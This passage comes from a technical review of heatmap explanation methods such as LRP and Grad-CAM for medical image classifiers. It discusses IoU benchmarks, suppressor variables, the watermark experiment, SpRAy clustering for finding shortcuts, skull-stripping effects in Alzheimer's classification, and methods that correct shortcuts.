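| LRP | 5.7 | 22.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 |
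| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the eleven methods on ImaGenome, but its recall was 99.9%, so it may have marked most of the image. If it marked the whole image, its IoU would equal the share of the X-ray inside the boxes, which would be about 39% on ImaGenome and 8% on VinDr-CXR. Marking everything works well only when the boxes are large, and the method fell behind occlusion on VinDr-CXR.

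LRP had the second-lowest IoU on all three data sets, a poor result on a benchmark that had dealt with the main objection to expert outlines. But the models were transformer language models, for which the outcome depends heavily on how LRP treats attention and layer normalisation, so the result does not carry over to a convolutional classifier.

Xiong and colleagues also propose a method that blacks out one anatomical region at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. It reached an average IoU of 37.9%. The benchmark suits this method because both select regions by the effect of altering them.

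### The effect of the threshold

Before calculating IoU, an analyst has to turn the heatmap into a region, usually by keeping all pixels above some fraction of the highest value. If an LRP map has one pixel with relevance 100 and fifty with relevance 25, a threshold of 0.2 keeps all 51, but a threshold of 0.3 keeps only one. If the fifty pixels cover the lesion exactly, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the IoU from about 0.98 to 0.

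In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) measured this effect on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a classifier for melanoma and seven methods that did not include LRP. Three of them illustrate the result:

| Method | IoU at threshold 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
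| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

XRAI, which ranks whole regions instead of pixels, scores highest at the two lower thresholds, but LIME scores higher than XRAI at 0.7. LIME's score is the same at every threshold, as it would be for a map with only two values.

Aksoy proposes combining the IoU from 19 thresholds into one score, so that researchers can't pick the threshold that gives the best result. The combined score still depends on lesion size. Grad-CAM scored 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones, while a blurred version of integrated gradients scored 0.096 on both, so Grad-CAM would rank below it on small lesions and above it on large ones.

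When Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for three of their methods, the average IoU of integrated gradients rose from 13.2% to 26.4%, which moved it from last to first among the three. They did not report a tuned result for LRP. Saporta and colleagues tried two ways of setting the threshold and reached similar conclusions with both, so the choice does not always matter. A study can check whether it does by reporting results for several thresholds.

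### What inspection by eye can support

Many papers describe how the heatmaps look without using outlines. One example is *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, by Hathalia, Elegbede and Liu (2026). They trained one small convolutional network to tell normal X-rays from pneumonia and another to recognise COVID-19 as well. The networks were 95.4% and 95.7% accurate. They then compared sixteen versions of LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, visually inspecting the heatmaps for 13 further X-rays.

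In one pneumonia case, the bounded form of deep Taylor decomposition, the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, and the z-plus rule all concentrated relevance on the pale area in the lower lung. The epsilon rule scattered relevance over the lungs and their surroundings. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 produced a mixture of red and blue speckles.

Under some rules, the visible abnormality received positive relevance, as we would expect if the network responded to it. Inspecting the heatmaps can also reveal an obvious fault, such as strong relevance on the border of the image. But it cannot show that the three tidy maps are more faithful than the scattered one, because a network may rely on scattered details. The three tidy maps also don't count as separate confirmations, because they all use z-plus or its equivalent in the hidden layers.

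Hathalia and colleagues reduced every X-ray to 64 × 64 pixels, which may remove subtle findings. They split the data by image, so X-rays of one patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The two-class network was trained on X-rays of children aged one to five, but the inspected cases came from other collections.

Hathalia and colleagues measured the overlap between the heatmaps and outlines of the entire lungs as intersection over union (IoU). The highest average IoU, 0.77, came from patients with COVID-19 whose X-rays showed no pneumonia, while the best average for pneumonia was 0.57. Overlap with the lungs can therefore be highest when the X-ray shows the least disease, and they caution that it does not measure whether a heatmap locates a lesion.

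Visual inspection and the overlap measure also gave different results. The speckled map with α = 2 and β = 1 had the highest or joint-highest IoU in all four comparisons at the lower threshold. The way overlap was calculated may partly explain this. The researchers converted each heatmap to greyscale, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and kept all pixels at or above 0.5 or 0.7. If relevance runs from −1 to 1, rescaling turns a relevance of zero into 0.5, so irrelevant pixels pass the lower threshold. If every pixel passes, the IoU equals the lungs' share of the image, whatever the threshold. The speckled map scored 0.57 at both thresholds in both pneumonia comparisons, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The flat rule's score of 0.11 is also odd, since the paper describes that rule's maps as covering nearly the entire image.

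### Suppressors

Even a perfect classifier may have to rely on a suppressor. Suppose that a disease changes the brightness of one brain structure on MRI. The signal is 1 in patients and −1 in healthy people. The scanner adds an offset that differs from one machine to the next and affects the whole image equally. Let x₁ be the brightness of the structure and x₂ the brightness of a neck muscle that the disease does not affect:

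x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise.

If the noise, which here is the scanner's offset, is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3, a diagnosis based on the sign of x₁ is right only about 63% of the time. The muscle alone is useless for diagnosis, but x₁ − x₂ equals the signal, so a classifier that subtracts the muscle from the structure is always right. The best model therefore has to use the muscle, which is a suppressor variable.

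The heatmap of such a model depends on the scanner. The table below shows results for the same patient on three machines, with a class score of 1 each time. The z-plus column uses the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, which keeps only positive contributions.

| Scanner offset | x₁ | x₂ | Basic rule, structure and muscle | Z-plus, structure and muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 and −3 | 1 and 0 |
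| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

On the third machine, z-plus assigns all the relevance to the muscle, and the basic rule marks the diseased structure as evidence against the disease. A physician would conclude that the classifier bases its diagnosis on the neck muscle. A developer might mistake the muscle for a shortcut and remove it, which would reduce accuracy from 100% to 63%.

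A removal test would not reveal this problem. On the first machine, setting x₂ to zero raises the score from 1 to 4, which confirms only that the classifier uses the muscle. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), whose experiment is described below, cite a proof by Wilming and colleagues (2023) that common faithfulness measures give better scores to methods that assign importance to suppressors.

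Real scans have many possible suppressors. For example, the tissue around a lesion shows how bright that spot would have been without the lesion, so a network can detect the lesion by subtracting the brightness of the surrounding tissue. A heatmap would then mark healthy tissue next to the lesion, which would count as an error when compared with an expert's outline.

### Benchmarks with known answers

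Artificial data remove one uncertainty of expert outlines, because the designers decide which pixels carry information. Wilming and colleagues built such a benchmark in 2022 from linear data with suppressor variables. In 2024, Oliveira and colleagues used brain MRI with artificial lesions to examine how pre-training affects the quality of explanations.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) summarises these and two related benchmarks as showing that attribution methods widely tend to mark features outside the known answer. All the benchmarks come from overlapping groups of researchers, several of whom also wrote the summary.

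Knowing where an artificial lesion is doesn't show which part of it the network uses. If the lesion is 20 voxels wide, the network may need only its edge. Clark and colleagues object that the benchmark may also make the methods it tests look better than they are, because any method that responds to contrast can easily mark a lesion that stands out from its surroundings. They call for artificial lesions that match the brightness and texture of the surrounding tissue.

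### The watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues tested how much a heatmap depends on what the network has learned and how much on salience, their term for strong brightness, contrast or edges that catch the eye. Their design imitates a well-known case in which LRP marked a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

One experiment used three versions of a data set of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. For each version, convolutional networks were trained on five random splits of the data with five random starts.

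The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They had an AUC of 0.92 on similar test images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should receive much more relevance in the first group of networks than in the second. Clark and colleagues gave every network the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute relevance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so 1 means no special emphasis. These are the results for the two LRP rules, averaged over cats and dogs:

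| Training data | Epsilon, no watermark in the image | Epsilon, watermark present | Alpha-beta, no watermark in the image | Alpha-beta, watermark present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark predicts the class | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Watermark is uninformative | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| No watermarks | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a value of 1.9 means it received about 23% of the total absolute relevance. It received nearly as much when it was uninformative, and the most from networks trained on images without it. A simple edge filter, which uses no information from the networks, gave a value of 1.7.

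A statistical model quantifies this result with R², the share of the variation that a factor explains. Across all three groups of networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 67% of the variation for the epsilon rule, 54% for the alpha-beta rule, and between 45% and 67% for all five methods in the study. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained 3% for both LRP rules and 2% for the other three methods. This small effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction. Placing the watermark at random positions led to similar results.

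A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. Some networks had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when that link disappeared. For every method except deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, the lightness channel received more relevance in bright images than in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the link. The effect was somewhat stronger in networks that had learned it, especially under the alpha-beta rule, so Clark and colleagues do not rule out that a feature's informativeness also affects its relevance.

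### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the test image dominate the heatmaps, largely regardless of the model. The data strongly support part of this claim, that a highlighted watermark in one of these maps does not show that the network learned to use it as a sign of the class. Several features of the experiment make the broader claim less certain.

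The analysis used absolute relevance values. Suppose four watermark pixels have relevances of 2, 2, 1 and 1 in one network and 3, −3, 2 and −2 in another. The absolute totals are 6 and 10, but the signed totals are 6 and 0, so the watermark supports the class in the first network while its effects cancel in the second. A network with a shortcut could differ from one without it in this way, and the published measure would not capture it. Analysing signed relevance for the class "dog" would test LRP more fairly, since the method is meant to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

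A watermark can also affect a network that has not learned to use it. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs, but 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark and 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark evidently interfered with their decisions, so some of the relevance assigned to it may be correct. Clark and colleagues measured whether relevance followed the watermark's link with the class, but did not compare relevance with the change in each image's score when the watermark is removed.

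The settings also matter. Clark and colleagues used the software's defaults, with the epsilon rule throughout one version and the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) in the other. They did not test composites or special rules for the pixel layer. They also trained networks on images with inverted colour values, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The images contained the same information and accuracy was similar, but the watermark now received less relevance than the same area without it under the epsilon rule, while it still received more under the alpha-beta rule.

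The epsilon result follows from multiplying each pixel's value by its weight. A bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 contributes 1.8. In the inverted image its value is 0.1, and an equivalent network has a weight of −2 and a bias that is 2 higher. The pixel then contributes −0.2, and the bias makes up the difference. The flat rule ignores pixel values in the first layer, but it might still fail the watermark test.

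The watermark networks had batch normalisation after every convolution, and the paper does not mention merging these layers before applying LRP. All the networks had three convolutional layers and classified everyday photographs. Clark and colleagues defend the default settings because the methods' developers often recommend them and the original watermark study used the same α and β. They also object to tuning a method until it marks what experts have outlined, since it could then no longer reveal anything the experts had missed. These are good reasons to take the result seriously for ordinary practice, but they do not show that every LRP rule would fail.

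The experiment did not include medical images, but Clark and colleagues note that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out visually too. In the multiple sclerosis study by Eitel, Soehler and colleagues, some of the lesions' disproportionate relevance could reflect their brightness alone. Calculating the lesions' share of the raw scan's total brightness and of an edge filter's output would show how much, without further training.

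### Two standards for a correct explanation

Researchers disagree about whether a heatmap that marks a suppressor is wrong. Haufe and colleagues (2024) argue, and Clark and colleagues agree, that the field needs formal definitions of correctness that follow from the purpose of the explanation. In 2022, Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The neck muscle fails this condition, so any relevance assigned to it would be incorrect.

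Clark and colleagues base their argument on how people use heatmaps. Someone looking for a new sign of disease would study the muscle and find nothing. Someone looking for shortcuts would raise a false alarm and might damage a good classifier. They observe that their networks trained on the uninformative watermark worked equally well with and without it, so the networks needed no correction.

The opposing view is that a heatmap should explain the model. A map that is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense has to include the muscle, because the model subtracts it. A map that left it out would suggest that the classifier needs only the diseased structure. A hospital that then cropped the neck out of its scans would discover the omission through wrong diagnoses. Clark and colleagues themselves note that changes in suppressors can make a model fail on new data.

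Applied pixel by pixel, the association condition also forbids marking features that are informative only together. For example, a disease might make the two sides of a structure differ in brightness, with either side equally likely to be the brighter one. If each side is bright in half of the patients and half of the healthy people, neither side alone is associated with the disease, even though the two together determine the diagnosis.

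The two standards answer different questions, and an analyst can ask both. Clark and colleagues describe work by Weichwald and colleagues (2015) that combines a model using all features with a separate statistical test of each feature. Applied to the regions of a scan, this gives four cases:

| | Associated with the disease on its own | No association on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses the region | Sign of the disease or shortcut | Suppressor, or informative only in combination |
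| The classifier does not use the region | Information the classifier missed | Irrelevant |

A heatmap that has passed a removal test helps determine the row, and the labels of the scans determine the column. In the scanner example, x₁ differs on average between patients and healthy people and x₂ does not, so this comparison identifies the muscle as a possible suppressor before anyone removes it. The top left cell still contains both real signs of disease and shortcuts. A hospital's lettering on an X-ray can be as strongly associated with the disease as a lesion is, so telling them apart requires knowing how the images were produced.

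## Finding and removing shortcuts with relevance

In several of the studies above, researchers used heatmaps to confirm a shortcut they already suspected or had planted, as with the coloured squares in tumour slides. A developer working with an unfamiliar data set has to find the shortcut first, and a few heatmaps may not reveal it. If a shortcut affects 5% of the images, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen heatmaps will show no sign of it.

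### The source tag on the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The neural network's LRP heatmaps marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

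Clark and colleagues found that watermarks can receive high relevance from networks that have not learned to use them, so the heatmaps alone would not have proved that the classifier relied on the tag. Altering the pictures gave stronger evidence. Cutting out the tag clearly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged, so the weakening is unlikely to be due to damage to the picture. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

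Lapuschkin and colleagues call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The neural network had a different shortcut and used image padding to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so a program padded the borders of the others, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing how the program padded the images strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this shortcut, and found it only when they grouped the heatmaps automatically.

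### Clustering the heatmaps of a whole class

Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), covers the first four steps below. The fifth tests what it finds.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is and group similar ones into clusters.
4. Inspect the images in each cluster and note what they share in the highlighted places.
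5. Add the suspected feature to some images, remove it from others, and measure how far the class score changes.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The constant σ determines how quickly similarity falls as the heatmaps diverge. With all the similarities in a matrix S and the sum of each row on the diagonal of a matrix D, spectral clustering calculates the eigenvalues of

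L = I − D⁻¹S,

where I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of clusters. Suppose there are four heatmaps in two identical pairs, and that heatmaps from different pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.18, 1 and 1, and the jump after the second points to two clusters. The eigenvectors give each heatmap a few coordinates, so an analyst can plot the heatmaps as points and see which lie together.

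For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters of heatmaps. One cluster highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings, and two highlighted the source tag, one in landscape pictures and the other in portrait pictures. The tag probably formed two clusters because resizing the heatmaps to the same shape left it in different places. A ruler or plaster that can lie anywhere in a skin image could therefore be hard to find by comparing pixels. Comparing the total relevance of each channel in a hidden layer avoids this problem, because the total doesn't depend on where the object lies.

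Anders and colleagues provide software for the whole procedure. Zennit computes the heatmaps, and CoRelAy runs the preprocessing and clustering on a single computer. CoRelAy stores intermediate results, so users can change the clustering method without repeating the earlier steps. ViRelAy is a web application where users can explore the images, heatmaps and clusters together, and bookmark and share what they find.

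Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy identifies the images that contain a known shortcut. SpRAy was almost always right on synthetic images with a light or dark background. On photographs of faces with a watermark of varying opacity, it assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so they drew most of the cluster boundaries by hand in ViRelAy. They knew what they were looking for, and they question whether someone without that knowledge could find the same clusters.

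In one of their experiments, the intended shortcut was a colour difference between tissue images from two hospitals. SpRAy instead separated out a few images with a black bar across them. Delzer and Bender count this as a failure, but the bar appeared in only one class, so it could have been a second shortcut. Testing this would have required the fifth step.

Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, which were linked to how common pneumonia was at each hospital. To test such a marker, a developer could paint over it. This test needs a control, so the developer would also paint over an equally large patch elsewhere on a separate copy of the X-ray. If only the first change affects the score, the classifier is using the marker. The developer could also run the test in reverse by adding the marker to X-rays from another hospital.

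### Shortcuts with no visible location

A shortcut can lack a specific location. Suppose a scanner makes every voxel slightly brighter, and this added brightness has a total relevance of 2, spread evenly over a million voxels. The hippocampus has a total relevance of 1, spread evenly over 500 voxels. Each hippocampal voxel then has 1,000 times the relevance of an average voxel elsewhere, so a heatmap shows only the hippocampus, although the added brightness contributed twice as much to the score.

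Clustering the heatmaps of a hidden layer may still separate the scanners if some channels respond to the difference between them. A more direct test is to use the records kept with the scans to compare the disease scores of similar healthy people scanned on different machines. If the scores are consistently higher on one machine, the classifier probably responds to the machine, whatever the heatmaps look like.

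### Skull removal in Alzheimer's classification

Programs that prepare brain scans often delete the skull and other tissue around the brain, a step called skull-stripping. It is meant to remove irrelevant information, but it also creates a sharp edge between the brain and a black background.

Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, examined its effect using 264 scans of 128 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 378 scans of 290 healthy people. They trained networks on scans with and without the skull. They also trained networks on scans with the skull while rewarding them for placing relevance inside the brain. The table gives the balanced accuracy:

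| Alignment to a reference brain | Skull left in | Skull removed | Skull left in, relevance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Non-linear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

A simple statistical model that used only the volumes of the brain, its grey matter and its ventricles reached 82.0%, about the same as the best unguided network. The heatmaps fit this result, because they suggest that the unguided networks relied mainly on the overall shape of the brain.

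Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, followed this up with 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They made every voxel above a brightness threshold white and the rest black, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter, then trained new networks on these images. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan is little more than a silhouette of the brain.

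| Image | Accuracy with the skull | Accuracy without the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

At the lowest threshold, accuracy on skull-stripped images was still 78.1%. With the skull left in, sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold were only about 62% to 63%. In the LRP heatmaps for skull-stripped scans, most relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. The silhouette network's heatmaps correlated at 0.58 with those of the network trained on skull-stripped scans with their original grey values, and at 0.13 with those of the network trained on ordinary scans with the skull.

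In 2025, Tinauer and colleagues concluded that skull-stripping leads networks to learn a shortcut. Their results show convincingly that a network can classify these scans almost as well without the grey values. It is less clear that this is a shortcut, because the outline of the brain also changes as the brain shrinks, and Tinauer and colleagues describe volume as a well-established marker. The network could be detecting shrinkage or differences in where the software cut. Preparing the test scans with a second skull-stripping program would help to separate these explanations, since the cut would change while the patients' anatomy stayed the same.

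The similar accuracies also don't prove that the network trained on grey values ignored them, since networks can be equally accurate for different reasons. The heatmaps don't prove this either, because they used the z-plus rule, which gives black voxels no relevance, and the published averages show only the top 40% of the relevance. A network could have used the texture of the brain in ways that these maps don't show.

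### Training a network to keep its relevance inside the brain

The guided networks of 2022 computed a heatmap at every training step and included it in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ − Σᵥ RᵥMᵥ.

The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. For each class i, yᵢ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. In the second sum, Rᵥ is the relevance of voxel v, and the mask Mᵥ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Relevance inside the brain lowers the loss. Because the total relevance is fixed for a given output, increasing it inside the brain reduces it outside.

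Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the backward pass starts from that value. The first term of the loss is 0.22. If the relevance inside the brain sums to 0.3, the loss is −0.08. If it sums to 0.7, the loss falls to −0.48, even though the prediction is the same.

The guided networks placed their relevance in deep tissue next to the ventricles and had the highest balanced accuracy for every type of alignment. But Tinauer and colleagues had no separate test set and selected their networks using the same scans on which they report accuracy. The best result, 86.2%, also varied by about 6 percentage points between the five parts of the data. Its 4-point lead over the three brain volumes is therefore uncertain.

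A heatmap that stays inside the brain doesn't prove that the network uses nothing outside it. Suppose one unit adds 3 for a sign of shrinkage in the brain and subtracts 2 for a bright spot in the neck that appears mostly in healthy people's scans. When the shrinkage is present, the unit's activation is 3 without the spot and 1 with it. The z-plus rule, which the guided networks used, assigns all the relevance to the brain in both cases because it leaves out negative contributions. The loss therefore doesn't penalise this use of the neck, and training could encourage it.

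Once training rewards a network for producing a certain kind of heatmap, that heatmap is no longer independent evidence of what the network uses. The same applies to the R2* study described earlier. A better test is to swap the tissue outside the brain between scans of patients and healthy people and see whether the scores change. The mask also can't prevent shortcuts inside the brain, such as a difference in contrast between scanners.

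### Suppressing an internal direction

Another group of corrections, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), changes the network's hidden activations. The developer first labels each image with q = 1 if it contains the shortcut and q = 0 if it does not. According to Delzer and Bender, Pahde and colleagues proposed the following estimate in 2025 for the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations a of a chosen layer:

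v = cov(a, q) / var(q).

Because q is either 0 or 1, v is the average activation of images with the shortcut minus that of images without it. All the images should come from one class, because otherwise the difference would also include signs of the disease.

One version, P-ClArC, scales v to a length of 1 and replaces the activations by

a′ = a − v · (vᵀ(a − z)),

where z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. This gives every image the same amount of activation along v, so later layers can no longer use differences in that direction.

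The correction works well only if the direction v is accurate. Suppose the first of two hidden units responds to the disease and the second to a plaster on the skin. An image has activations (3, 2), and z is (1, 1). With the correct direction, (0, 1), the activations become (3, 1), which removes only the effect of the plaster. If v is instead estimated from a few unusual images as (0.6, 0.8), the activations become (1.8, 0.4), and the network loses much of the evidence for the disease.

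RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with an additional penalty. In its simplest form, the loss is

L = prediction loss + λ · (∇ₐf(a) · v)²,

where f is the class score, ∇ₐf(a) is its gradient with respect to the activations, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets measures how much the score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the shortcut. The penalty encourages the network to make that change small.

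Both methods can act on several channels at once, which would be useful if the skin classifier described earlier represents plasters in more than one channel.

### The 2026 comparison of corrections

Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with three others:

| Method | How it corrects the network | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group | Group labels for a small set of images, ideally not used in training |
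| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | Group labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC | Removes differences along the shortcut's direction | Shortcut labels for a representative sample, with and without the shortcut in one class |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | The same labels as P-ClArC |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds generated images in which only the shortcut has changed | An image generator and an expert to judge its images |

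A group consists of images with the same class and the same shortcut label, such as tumour images from one hospital. CFKD does not need shortcut labels. Its generator alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert decides whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label.

The five data sets contained synthetic squares, two kinds of labelled faces, breast cancer tissue from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. Delzer and Bender made two versions of each except the follicles, which gave nine tests. In the symmetric version, the shortcut appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so the rarest groups contained eight training images and two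 validation images.

An ordinary network trained on the symmetric tissue images reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation images, but only 55.3% on test images in which all four groups were equally common. The next table gives the average accuracy over the four groups when the methods had correct group labels:

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Tissue, symmetric | Tissue, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
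| Uncorrected | 51.1% | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two, but on the asymmetric tissue images its accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging the generated tissue images requires expert knowledge. P-ClArC was the only explanation-based method that improved the average in every test.

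The comparison favoured CFKD because its "expert" was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods never received. In practice, a human expert would have to supply that knowledge. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly, whereas its developers recommend using new images for the correction. The follicle results are imprecise because the test set had only about 150 images.

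The ranking is less useful to a hospital that doesn't have group labels. When Delzer and Bender used labels from SpRAy, the accuracy of RR-ClArC on follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. For four of the nine data set versions, SpRAy's labels were too poor to use. P-ClArC still improved all five remaining versions, and its result on follicles was slightly better than with the correct labels, at 78.3% instead of 76.6%.

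That surprising improvement probably came from how they chose settings for each method. They kept the version with the best average group accuracy on the validation images, even though accuracy in a rare group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The follicle set had more images in its rare groups, but the choice was unreliable there too. With the correct labels, another version of P-ClArC would have reached 81.1% on the test images, but they did not select it because its validation result was lower. A hospital planning such a correction should first collect more images from the rare groups, such as healthy tissue from the hospital that mostly treats cancer, and reserve some of them for choosing and testing the corrected network.
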